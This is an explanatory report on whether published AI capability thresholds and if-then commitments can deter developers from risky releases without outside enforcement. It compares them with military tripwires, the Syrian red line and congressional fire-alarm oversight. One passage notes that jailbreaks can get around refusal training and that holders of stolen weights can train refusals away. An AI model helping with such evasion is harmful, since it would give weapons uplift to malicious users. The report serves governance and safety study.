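# Can AI capability thresholds deter risky deployment when nothing enforces them?

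## What is a capability threshold, and what would it mean for one to deter?

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator says some response is due. The response might be a new safeguard, a delay before release, or a halt to training. These thresholds apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models, the ones behind chatbots and coding agents. They mostly concern a few severe dangers: help with chemical or biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

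Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. These documents set out which dangers the company will test for, what finding would count as reaching a threshold, and what the company will do if a model reaches one. Anthropic wrote one of the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025. It added that most such efforts remain voluntary and that few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their frameworks.

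Some of these documents contain no promise to stop anything. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, compares the policies of twelve companies. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), METR counted nine that set capability thresholds, nine that give conditions for halting deployment, and eight that give conditions for halting development.

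### Tests, thresholds and promises

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and in this report especially whether it could help someone cause severe harm. Evaluators may ask the model questions about virology, or have it attack a simulated corporate network and count how many steps of the attack it completes. To interpret the score, someone has to decide beforehand which level of ability matters, and that level is the threshold.

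*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model; the European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts models above 10^25 operations into a stricter class. Compute is easy to measure, even early in development, but it is a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold states how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risks nearly that reliably. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger than compute and easier to test than risk.

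Koessler and colleagues advised companies to work out a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. Capability thresholds are also the most common type in practice, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Before a large training run or a release, the developer tests the model and compares the result with the threshold. If the model exceeds it, the developer adds safety measures and repeats the test and comparison.

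An if-then commitment joins the threshold to a promise that if a model reaches the stated ability, the developer will delay release or further development until the stated safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it mostly through a single example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

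### The amateur and the weapon

Suppose a model could coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, answering questions as a human expert would. Karnofsky put the threshold at the point where the amateur would have a substantial chance of success with a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes to the primer, the amateur has a college education, no deep expertise in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A "substantial" chance there might mean more than 10 percent.

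If a model has this ability, its developer has two duties. It may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and it must store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both duties are needed because users can get around refusal training, the usual safeguard, with patterns of dialogue known as jailbreaks, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot meet both duties should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky wrote that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

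The ideal experiment to test whether a model had reached this point would give amateurs the model and basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but evaluators can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, to learn which steps amateurs find hardest, and build quick tests from the transcripts. Or they can ask the model questions about biology, which was the common practice in 2024. A model that fails easy questions is presumably far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't show how close a model is. A commitment can therefore include a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest the ability is near.

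In a companion paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed matching each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes, no practical test can show that it lacks the dangerous ability, so the developer should arguably act as though the model has it. Karnofsky's criteria for choosing thresholds include a plausible route to catastrophe, with damage above $100 billion as one benchmark, and precautions hard enough to need advance planning. He used the criteria to suggest six candidate thresholds, covering weapons, cyber operations, mass persuasion and automated AI research. The paper explicitly did not address enforcement.

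In 2024 Karnofsky thought the best models were not close to the weapons threshold. Since then, the easy tests have largely stopped providing reassurance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. Laboratory work, however, also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial close to Karnofsky's approximation, in which novices, with or without AI, attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The trial tested models from mid-2025, but the paper did not appear until February 2026. Anthropic (2026) complained of this kind of delay when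 it announced the third version of its framework, and called the results of an extensive laboratory trial it had supported ambiguous.

### Four jobs for a threshold

People who argue about whether thresholds work often have different jobs in mind. A threshold can inform, bind, coordinate or deter.

To inform is to tell outsiders that a danger is near. Anthropic hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. In 2026 it reported that this mostly had not happened, because its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them. Information can deter a developer only if the people who receive it respond by imposing consequences.

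A threshold binds when it holds a developer to its own plan, with the board and staff restraining colleagues who would rather ship the product. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives this as an original goal of such policies, which were meant to make a company work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly named. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee who had led the rewriting of its framework, believed that the company's defences against jailbreaks in weapons-related areas would have been weaker without the policy. This is an insider's judgement, though a specific one. Karnofsky also wrote that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal, but some outsiders had understood otherwise. Under the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy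 as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

Shared thresholds could help rival developers coordinate. A developer that stops alone loses ground and may not make the world much safer, since a competitor can release a similar model. If all of them adopted the same threshold and could check one another's results, each would know when the others were due to stop. The prospect of rivals abandoning their restraint in response would then deter a developer from abandoning its own. Anterola and colleagues found present thresholds too different for this. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. They warned that weak or uncheckable thresholds at one company put pressure on the others to match them. Karnofsky is more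 pessimistic and thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The 2024 primer already allowed for an escape clause, under which a developer could drop its commitments if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it.

The remaining function of a threshold is to deter, which means making the developer expect a penalty from someone else if it goes ahead anyway. That penalty could come from the public, if customers leave, employees resign or investors lose confidence. It could also come from a state, through fines, orders to withdraw a model or the loss of government contracts.

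These jobs can conflict. If declaring a threshold reached commits a company to an expensive pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the 2026 revision, lists this among Anthropic's justifications for the change. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, but maintained that the company had not made unreasonable calls. A penalty triggered by the developer's own announcement may therefore deter the announcement without deterring the deployment.

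### What deterrence requires

Deterrence means keeping an actor from doing something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Army, describes the two classic methods. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, for example by stationing a strong local army in an invader's way. Deterrence by punishment leaves the action possible but threatens a penalty afterwards. A rule that no company may release a model without an inspector's approval would come close to denial. A fine for releasing a model without the promised safeguards would be punishment.

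Either method needs a line, a way to see when someone crosses it, a response, and belief in the response. A little arithmetic shows how the parts depend on one another. Let *G* be what a developer gains by releasing a model without the promised safeguards, *p* the chance that others find out, *q* the chance that they then respond, and *C* the cost of their response to the developer. A developer that cares only about the expected cost will hold back when

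*p* × *q* × *C* > *G*.

In a hypothetical case, an early release is worth $200 million and the penalty is $1 billion. Outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing and, if they notice, a 20% chance of acting. The expected cost is then $100 million, so the release is still profitable. Tripling either the penalty or the chance that outsiders act would raise the expected cost to $300 million, more than the release is worth. If there is no chance that outsiders notice, or no chance that they act, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

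Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimates of these quantities. Mazarr and colleagues stress that a deterrent works only through the perceptions of the party it is aimed at, and that decision-makers weigh an action against its alternatives. For an AI company, the alternative to release may be that a competitor releases first, which makes *G* larger.

Current thresholds fall short on each part. The line is often vague, and *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda, warns that without measurable definitions companies can easily "move the goalposts" when the next model arrives. Crossings are hard to detect because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, companies often rely on private tests that third parties cannot check. Criminologists have long known that detection matters, and a paper on deterrence from NSI (2024), a research firm, notes that deterrence requires surveillance, so that people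 think they are likely to be caught. As for the response, an if-then commitment specifies what the developer must do once a model reaches the threshold, such as improve security. It usually does not specify what happens to a developer that fails to do so, which gives developers little reason to expect a penalty.

### Tripwires, fire alarms and red lines

Karnofsky calls dangerous abilities "tripwires", a term with a military history. A military tripwire is a small force, too weak to stop an invasion, whose loss would draw in a much larger one. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous. The attacker trips the wire and someone else responds. With a capability threshold, the same developer builds the model, runs the test, judges whether the model has reached the threshold, and carries out the response.

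A fire alarm is a signal that tells many people at once that a danger is real and that acting on it is acceptable. Scholars of government also use the phrase for complaints from outsiders that prompt an overseer to investigate. A red line marks a use, ability or effect that nobody should permit, whether or not anyone has arranged a response. Writers on AI safety also use "tripwire" for a device inside an AI system that shuts it down automatically at signs of trouble. A capability threshold instead has to influence the people who decide what to do with the system.

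### Who makes the developer pay

A developer that ignores its threshold may face no penalty, an informal one or a legal one. With no penalty, the developer deploys anyway and perhaps rewrites its framework. An informal penalty is harm that the law doesn't impose, such as bad press or the loss of customers and staff. A legal penalty is one that a court or public authority can impose.

An enforced consequence is a penalty that someone other than the developer can and will impose if the developer ignores a threshold. It can be legal or informal. A fine set in law does not count if no agency has the staff or the will to pursue it. A big customer's departure could count if the customer can check compliance and has made plain that it would leave. Although Karnofsky considers embarrassment inside the company a strong incentive, it does not count because managers can decide to stop being embarrassed.

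Informal penalties have sometimes worked between states. Mazarr and colleagues cite the historian Paul Schroeder on the Concert of Europe, the nineteenth-century arrangement among the great powers. A reckless government risked losing its standing and its voice, and Schroeder judged this threat highly effective in many cases. The threat depended on other governments being ready to shut the offender out.

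An essay on the OECD's AI policy site argues that neither fines nor criminal penalties can deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and after the worst catastrophes nobody may be left to collect the penalty. A threshold partly avoids this problem, because a regulator could penalise a company for releasing a model that crosses it without safeguards, before anyone is harmed. This requires a body with the power to inspect and punish. Anterola and colleagues say outsiders could audit their proposed common thresholds now, but could enforce them only once such a body exists.

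In the 2024 primer, Karnofsky predicted that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and imagined regulation built on tested commitments from about two years later. That time has come. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of the frameworks into law, but most of the promises still depend on the companies that made them to keep them. Can a threshold lead a developer to hold back a dangerous model when the developer expects no enforced consequence for ignoring the threshold? If not, what would someone outside the company have to add?

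## How does a military tripwire deter, and how well does it work?

During the Cold War, the United States, Britain and France kept about 12,000 soldiers in West Berlin, an enclave deep inside communist East Germany. The Soviet army could have overrun them quickly. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asked, "What can 7,000 American troops do, or 12,000 Allied troops?" and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He used the garrison to explain how a force too weak to win a battle might still deter an attack.

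The garrison was meant to make a promise to defend an ally more believable. Such a promise is easy to make, but keeping it may bring heavy losses, so an enemy has reason to doubt it. Treaties do not remove the doubt. France abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 despite their alliance, and the North Atlantic Treaty lets each member decide what help to give. Nuclear weapons increased the doubt, because an American president who fought for Berlin might lose New York to a Soviet nuclear strike.

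### Schelling's argument

The soldiers stand where an invader cannot avoid them, so any attack on the city will kill Americans. Schelling argued that the United States could not then stay out, because its pride and reputation would be at stake and the public might demand revenge. A much larger American force would enter the war, and the fighting might turn nuclear. Soviet leaders could foresee this, so they would leave the city alone.

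Glenn Snyder, another early theorist of deterrence, stressed in 1961 that the purpose of a tripwire is to commit a distant power more firmly than a treaty can, not to reveal an attack, since anyone would notice the Soviet army crossing the border. Later scholars call this kind of commitment "tying hands", meaning that the defender makes backing out worse for itself than fighting.

Nobody can hide an invasion, so *p* is close to 1 in the previous section's inequality, *p* × *q* × *C* > *G*. The strength of the deterrent then depends on *q*, the chance that the larger force comes, and *C*, the loss that force would inflict on the attacker. Suppose that a city is worth 1 unit to the attacker and that it would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war. Even a 1-in-500 chance of that war would outweigh the gain. If the larger force could only inflict a conventional defeat, with a loss of 4 units, the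 attacker would be deterred only if it put the chance above 25%. The garrison itself adds almost nothing to *C*. It deters by raising *q*, and it has no effect if there is no larger force to send or if the attacker does not believe that the force will come.

### Do deaths bring in the larger force?

Schelling treated a military response to the killing of tripwire troops as close to automatic. The political scientists Poast and Reiter (2021) doubt this in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, because governments have often accepted such losses without responding, or pulled out. The United States withdrew its troops from Lebanon after the 1983 Beirut bombing and from Somalia after the 1993 losses in Mogadishu. In autumn 1941, attacks on two American destroyers in the Atlantic killed 126 people. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and navy recruitment fell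 by 15%.

MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* mentions a more recent example, the January 2024 drone strike in which an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers. The United States bombed militias in Iraq and Syria in response but did not go to war with Iran. None of these episodes quite matches Berlin, where the troops represented a promise to defend a particular place against a particular enemy. But they show that a government can avoid war after its soldiers are killed, which Schelling thought nearly impossible in Berlin.

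Survey experiments can test the public's part in the argument more directly. In *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (Good Authority, 2018), Ward and Musgrave showed 1,200 online participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features, including the number of American troops in the victim country, and asked about support for intervention. Compared with having no troops there, the presence of either a few thousand or tens of thousands raised support by about three percentage points.

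Other features mattered much more. Support was about 15 points lower when the operation would probably fail than when it was almost certain to succeed, and about 17 points lower when participants expected more than 10,000 American casualties instead of several hundred. An alliance treaty raised support by about five points, so in this experiment a written promise did at least as much as the soldiers who were supposed to make up for its weakness.

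Schelling's argument depends on the deaths of American troops, but in these scenarios nobody had yet attacked them. A working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), reported two experiments in which attackers struck troops abroad. Support for escalation rose only modestly, and the pattern of answers suggested that respondents wanted revenge more than they worried about the country's reputation. *The tripwire effect* (2023) combined scenario comparisons like those from 2018 with experiments using short written stories, and concluded that the effect on Americans is at best far weaker than analysts and policymakers commonly assume.

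Reading a paragraph about deaths on a screen is a poor substitute for seeing pictures of coffins, and a president may respond to an attack before any polls are taken. Leaders also shape what the public wants. Rachel Stein found that vengeful publics rarely force a reluctant leader to fight, but that a leader who wants war can use rhetoric to draw on the desire for revenge. If she is right, the deaths of a garrison make it easier for a willing president to intervene but do much less to compel a reluctant one, which is what the tripwire was supposed to do.

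### Did American presidents want their hands tied?

Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, goes further, arguing that governments avoid binding themselves in this way because they would rather stay free to back down than let an incident drag them into a war they do not want. Reiter examined the small American deployments to Europe that scholars usually cite as tripwires, and concluded that the Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations did not send them for that purpose. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American officials saw that the deaths of soldiers might pull the country into war, so they took steps to make such deaths less likely.

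If a defender is visibly trying to keep its soldiers out of danger, an attacker can infer that it is also looking for ways to avoid the larger war. But Reiter's evidence is mostly about what the defender intended, and a garrison could frighten Moscow even if Washington did not send it for that purpose.

Berlin is weak evidence that the garrison deterred Moscow, because there may have been no planned attack to deter. Poast and Reiter cite archives, opened since Schelling wrote, which indicate that Soviet leaders never intended to invade West Berlin, even in the crisis years. In 1961 East German and Soviet officials were worried about the many refugees leaving through the city. They discussed closing the border, which they did by building the Wall, and how the West would react, but they did not discuss an invasion even as a contingency.

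This seriously weakens the standard example, though it may not refute it. Officials seldom plan attacks they consider hopeless, so the archives might contain no attack plans whether the deterrent worked very well or was never needed. Berlin therefore cannot count as a clear success, and supporters of tripwires need other cases.

### Attackers who hoped to win quickly

An attacker that expects a response may still attack if it thinks it can seize the territory before the response arrives. Strategists call this a *fait accompli*. Once the attacker has dug in, the defender must decide whether recovering the territory is worth a long and bloody war. Poast and Reiter consider this the main danger of relying on a small force, and their best evidence comes from Korea.

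In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. The United States then withdrew most of its soldiers. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained, and American officials described the remaining force as a tripwire. Kim returned in early 1950 with a plan to win within days, and in April Stalin approved it, insisting on speed so that the Americans would have no time "to come to their senses". The invasion began on 25 June. When Stalin heard that the North Koreans had shot down American bombers, he urged Kim to hurry.

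The United States did send the larger force, as a tripwire is supposed to make a defender do, and the war lasted three years. The tripwire still failed to deter the attack because the attacker had not expected that response. Poast and Reiter list other aggressors who made similar mistakes. Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all expected democracies to accept a conquest rather than fight to reverse it.

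It is harder to say how much the troop withdrawal in Korea contributed. Between Stalin's refusal and his approval, the communists also won the civil war in China and the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb. Many historians used to blame a January 1950 speech in which Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, seemed to leave South Korea outside the line the United States would defend. Soviet and Chinese documents weaken that explanation, because they show that officials there privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen. But one of Stalin's reasons for caution in 1949 was that American troops would "interfere in case of hostilities". That could mean that 20,000 soldiers would slow the invasion or, as in Schelling's argument, that their presence would bring the United States into the war.

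The two scholars also apply their argument to Belgium in 1914, where Britain had no troops. Germany's war plan depended on crossing Belgium fast enough to defeat France before Russia was ready. The fortress city of Liège needed an estimated 60,000 defenders but had 25,000, and it fell only two days behind the German timetable. German generals assumed that Britain would enter the war but expected its army to arrive too late to matter. A token British force in Belgium would only have confirmed that Britain would fight, whereas one large enough to hold up the advance might have ruined the plan. Nobody can test what would have happened, but Germany did expect Britain to respond and attacked anyway.

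### What allies and statistics suggest

The argument matters in practice because governments have to decide which forces to station where. In *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018) proposed that the United States could reassure its allies better with unmanned weapons and offshore forces than by putting vulnerable soldiers in Poland. They changed their minds after surveying defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe. "Trivial Tripwires?", the article reporting the survey, compared small tripwires, large fighting forces, temporary shows of strength and offshore forces. The experts felt safest with fighting forces, such as a permanent base or a large deployment on the ground.

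Mastro, in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, questions how widely the result applies. In her view, a force is a tripwire because of the danger it is in, whatever its size. Its fighting value depends on the enemy it faces, and a passing warship or aircraft in Asia may run real risks and so show more resolve than the same visit would in Europe. The evidence is also about allies' confidence, which is valuable, but deterrence depends on whether the enemy decides to attack.

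*Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Army, related the location and type of American forces since the Second World War to the number of military disputes, from shows of force to war. Heavy ground forces, such as armoured units, had the clearest deterrent effect, especially when they were in the same region as the threatened ally but not necessarily on the front line. The researchers found little or no evidence that air and naval forces deterred.

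Light ground forces inside the threatened country, the closest thing in the data to a tripwire, were associated with more disputes but not more wars. Much of that finding comes from Japan, so it may not hold elsewhere. The statistics also don't establish cause, because the United States may send troops to places where trouble is already likely. Still, heavy forces such as tanks in a neighboring country seem to deter better than infantry on the border, even though they are less exposed. This is evidence against the view that soldiers deter because they are exposed to danger.

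The findings on crises look better for late commitments. About two-thirds of all international crises escalated to major clashes or war, but only a little over a quarter did when the United States sent forces to the area. None did when it sent ground troops. However, there were only about two dozen such deployments, and American ground troops mostly went where the United States already had bases and supplies. The deployments seem to have helped preserve the status quo, but they did not help the threatened countries get more of what they wanted. Frederick and colleagues warn that such deployments would be of little use against a capable enemy who attacked with little or no notice.

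### When a small force does deter

*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (Slack, 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, gives the fullest defence of the tripwire. Slack accepts that the original theory relied on the fear of nuclear war, and that conventional weapons rarely threaten enough punishment to replace that fear. A conventional tripwire must instead deter by convincing the attacker that it will lose whatever it seizes.

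In this version, a small force deters a conventional invasion under two conditions. First, the defender's people must be nationalistic enough to demand a response when a foreign army kills their soldiers, which Slack thinks is true of practically every modern state. Second, the defender must have the "capacity to escalate", the dissertation's term for being able to bring in enough troops after the fighting starts to stop the attacker from taking or keeping the territory.

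Slack's emphasis on holding territory differs from most writing on conventional deterrence, which concentrates on preventing a quick victory. If the defender is far stronger than the attacker, it can lose the opening battle, gather its army over weeks or months, and take the territory back. An attacker who knows this expects to gain little from speed. If the two are closer to equal, the defender needs forces that can arrive before the ally collapses.

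Slack tests the theory on three conflicts. The best evidence for it comes from Chad, a former French colony that neighbouring Libya repeatedly tried to control between 1978 and 1987. France sent in soldiers, withdrew them, and sent them back. Because France's power, regional interests and nearby bases stayed much the same, these troop movements are something like a natural experiment. When the French were absent, Libya regularly chose conventional war, regardless of what France had said. When a small French force was present, Libya changed its methods to avoid killing French soldiers. This restraint weakened late in the conflict, after rebel factions changed sides and Western arms helped Chad go on the offensive. Libya then bombed runways where it knew French forces were stationed.

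The Greek troops in Cyprus in 1974 were a tripwire that Greece could not reinforce against Turkey's stronger air force and navy. Turkey invaded despite their presence and deliberately attacked them. Greek political leaders threatened war and gave several orders to send help. Their generals thought this was foolish, undermined the orders and plotted against the government, which soon fell. The attack produced the political demand for a response that Schelling predicted, but Greece lacked the means to respond.

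In the 1950s, American warships served as a tripwire around Taiwan. China was preparing to invade the island in 1950 when the ships moved into the strait, and it did not try while they patrolled there. The smaller islands off the Chinese coast had no such constant protection. China delayed its plans to invade the Dachen Islands while American ships were visiting, then went ahead because the visits were only temporary. During its 1958 blockade of the island of Quemoy, China attacked only the supply convoys that had no American escorts. The United States also made nuclear threats in two of these crises, and Slack does not claim that they had no effect, but they do not explain why China's behaviour changed with the movements of the ships.

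Slack admits that a few cases cannot prove the theory. Even in those cases, Libya, China and other determined attackers kept pursuing their aims by means that did not involve killing the defender's soldiers, such as supporting rebels, imposing blockades or shelling unprotected targets. Slack therefore objects to studies that judge a tripwire by counting disputes, since an attacker who gives up on invasion may start more small disputes. The later RAND finding that light forces were associated with more disputes but not more wars is roughly what one would expect under this theory.

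Korea in 1950 is an awkward case for Slack because the United States had some soldiers in the country and could send many more, as it later did, yet North Korea still invaded. One could reply that a few hundred instructors are not a combat force placed in an invader's path, or that Stalin misjudged how fast reinforcements could come. Both replies are reasonable, but accepting either leaves fewer cases in which anyone could safely rely on a tripwire.

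These works disagree less than their titles suggest. Slack agrees with Poast and Reiter that soldiers' deaths deter nobody unless the defender can respond, and that the attacker must expect its invasion to fail. Both accept that a smaller force may be enough if reinforcements are close. They differ over whether the deaths commit the defender to fight, and over whether the strength to defeat the attacker must be in place before the war or can come later. On whether deaths commit the defender, the survey evidence supports the sceptics, though Chad and the Taiwan convoys suggest that attackers give more weight to the presence of foreign troops than American survey respondents do. Because deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, a tripwire may work even if the defender's public would have reacted weakly to the deaths.

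### The red line in Syria

Governments sometimes draw a line with words alone. In August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, President Obama said that the movement or use of large amounts of chemical weapons would be a red line for the United States. He said it would change his calculations, but not what he would do. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The American government blamed the Syrian army and put the death toll at 1,429, although some other estimates were much lower.

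Obama prepared to bomb Syria. On 29 August the British parliament voted against taking part, and two days later Obama announced that he would first ask Congress for approval, which looked unlikely. Russia then offered an alternative, and the air strikes never took place. Under an agreement reached in mid-September, Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

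Obama's threat to use force failed to prevent the chemical attack in Syria, but it later helped to remove most of the country's chemical arsenal without being carried out, although people usually describe it as a bluff. Air strikes would probably not have achieved as much. Syria and its Russian patron presumably agreed to the deal because they thought American strikes were still possible. Obama later defended his decision not to strike, arguing that proving you are willing to bomb a country is a bad reason to bomb it.

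Critics replied that the damage would appear elsewhere, as other governments learned to discount American threats, and many cited Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014. Scholars have long disputed whether reputations work like this. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press argued that they mostly do not, and that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. Press examined German views of Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British views of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev issued ultimatums over Berlin and let them lapse, yet Western leaders continued to take Soviet threats seriously because Soviet power was growing.

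Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation. A state with a reputation for firmness may face few challenges to begin with, and once a crisis has started, the challenger has already taken that reputation into account. They used statistics on disputes over many years to study which states were challenged, and found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

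Both findings could be true. Past behaviour may affect how often others test a government, while power and interests may matter most once a confrontation has begun. The seizure of Crimea cannot settle the matter, because Press's theory explains it without reference to Syria. Russia had a naval base there and overwhelming local strength, and the United States had no treaty obligation to fight for Ukraine. The effect that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe would be visible only across many cases.

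The Syrian government's later conduct is more revealing. From 2014 it attacked rebel areas with chlorine, a common industrial chemical it had not been required to surrender, and the United States did not respond with force. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Within days President Trump, who had not promised to use force, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later, after another chemical attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to the weapons programme.

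## How do fire alarms work in oversight, and can capability tests serve as one?

An AI developer can reach its own threshold in an experiment whose results only its staff see, whereas an invasion can't be hidden. The chance that others find out, *p* in the first section's inequality, may therefore be small. Someone has to notice that the developer has gone ahead without its safeguards and tell the people who could respond.

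Political scientists found a similar problem in the US Congress. Members give government agencies wide powers, know much less than the agencies about how those powers are used, and don't seem to spend much time checking. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that Congress does more checking than it appears to. Legislators can use "police patrols", looking for misconduct themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field visits and holding hearings. Or they can install "fire alarms", giving citizens and interest groups access to information, the right to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and help in organising, then waiting for someone to complain.

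In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Magazinnik explains that legislators would prefer fire alarms because outsiders do the monitoring and legislators spend their time only on problems that their voters care about and will give them credit for fixing. Alarms may also deter misconduct, since officials who expect a complaint have a reason to behave before anyone makes one.

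Fire-alarm oversight works best when an agency's mistakes hurt somebody who knows about it. A business that loses its licence will complain without prompting. If a developer releases a model that could coach an amateur through making a weapon, nobody has been harmed yet, and the first people to complain may be the victims of an attack. An earlier warning has to come from someone who has examined the model, such as the developer, an outside evaluator or an employee.

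### When is an alarm worth believing?

People who raise alarms have their own interests, and some of them lie. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) built a mathematical model in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* to work out when a legislator can learn from an informant who might be lying. In the model, an official has proposed replacing an existing policy with a new one. The legislator doesn't know which policy is better for them. The informant does, and reports that the new one is either better or worse. With probability *v*, a third party then reveals the truth, and an informant who lied incurs a penalty *t*. The legislator can also spend resources to investigate directly before accepting or rejecting the proposal.

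The expected penalty for lying is the penalty times the chance of exposure (*t* × *v*). If the penalty is 20 and the chance of exposure is 25%, the expected penalty is 5, so lying makes sense only for an informant who expects to gain more than 5. A legislator who is told that the new policy is worse still can't be sure that this is true, but can rule out that the policy is slightly better, because an informant would gain too little from lying about a small difference. The penalty needn't be large or certain, as long as liars are sometimes caught and punished.

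A penalty for lying is one of four conditions that help a legislator learn from a fire alarm. Another is the chance of verification, which discourages lying even without a penalty because a lie fails if it is discovered. The informant may also want the same outcome as the legislator, which leaves little reason to mislead. Finally, the legislator can observe what informed people put a lot of money or effort into, since they seldom do so over something that makes no difference to them. Except in a few extreme cases, none of these conditions is essential on its own. Without any of them, though, the legislator learns nothing from the alarm, and if direct investigation also takes too many resources, Lupia and McCubbins conclude that delegating power to the agency amounts to giving it away.

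In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) review later work on biased informants. Students complain to a professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low, but not when the assistant marks them too high, so a professor who relies on complaints will miss the marks that are too high. Informants with extreme views complain about trivial things until the overseer stops listening. Cameron and Gordon's own analysis is about elections, where a politician's challenger has a strong incentive to expose the politician's failures. They find that voters can learn a lot from a challenger's alarm, but only if they can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise the politician calls it fake and many people ignore it.

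A developer's report on its own model can count as an alarm in this sense, because Lupia and McCubbins allow the official under scrutiny to be the informant. A report that a model has reached a threshold is fairly believable because it commits the developer to paying for safeguards and invites awkward questions, although a company might also want to advertise how powerful its product is. A report that it has *not* is much weaker evidence, since it costs nothing and a developer eager to release the model would make it whether or not it was true. In the first section's hypothetical case, an early release was worth $200 million, and a small expected penalty for a false report would do little to offset that gain.

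The developer also has the advantage of designing the alarm. Rachel Potter, one of the scholars Magazinnik covers, objects that McCubbins and Schwartz portray agencies as more passive than they are. Agencies often move first and write procedures that suit them. An AI developer usually chooses the threshold, the tests and the passing score, all of which affect how easily the alarm goes off.

### Permission to act

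In 2017 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used "fire alarm" in a different sense in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay is about why people would fail to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, even as the signs accumulated. Yudkowsky pointed out that a ringing fire alarm is rather poor evidence of a fire, because most alarms are drills or malfunctions, and that smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence. Yet people who stay at their desks when they smell smoke will leave the building when the alarm rings.

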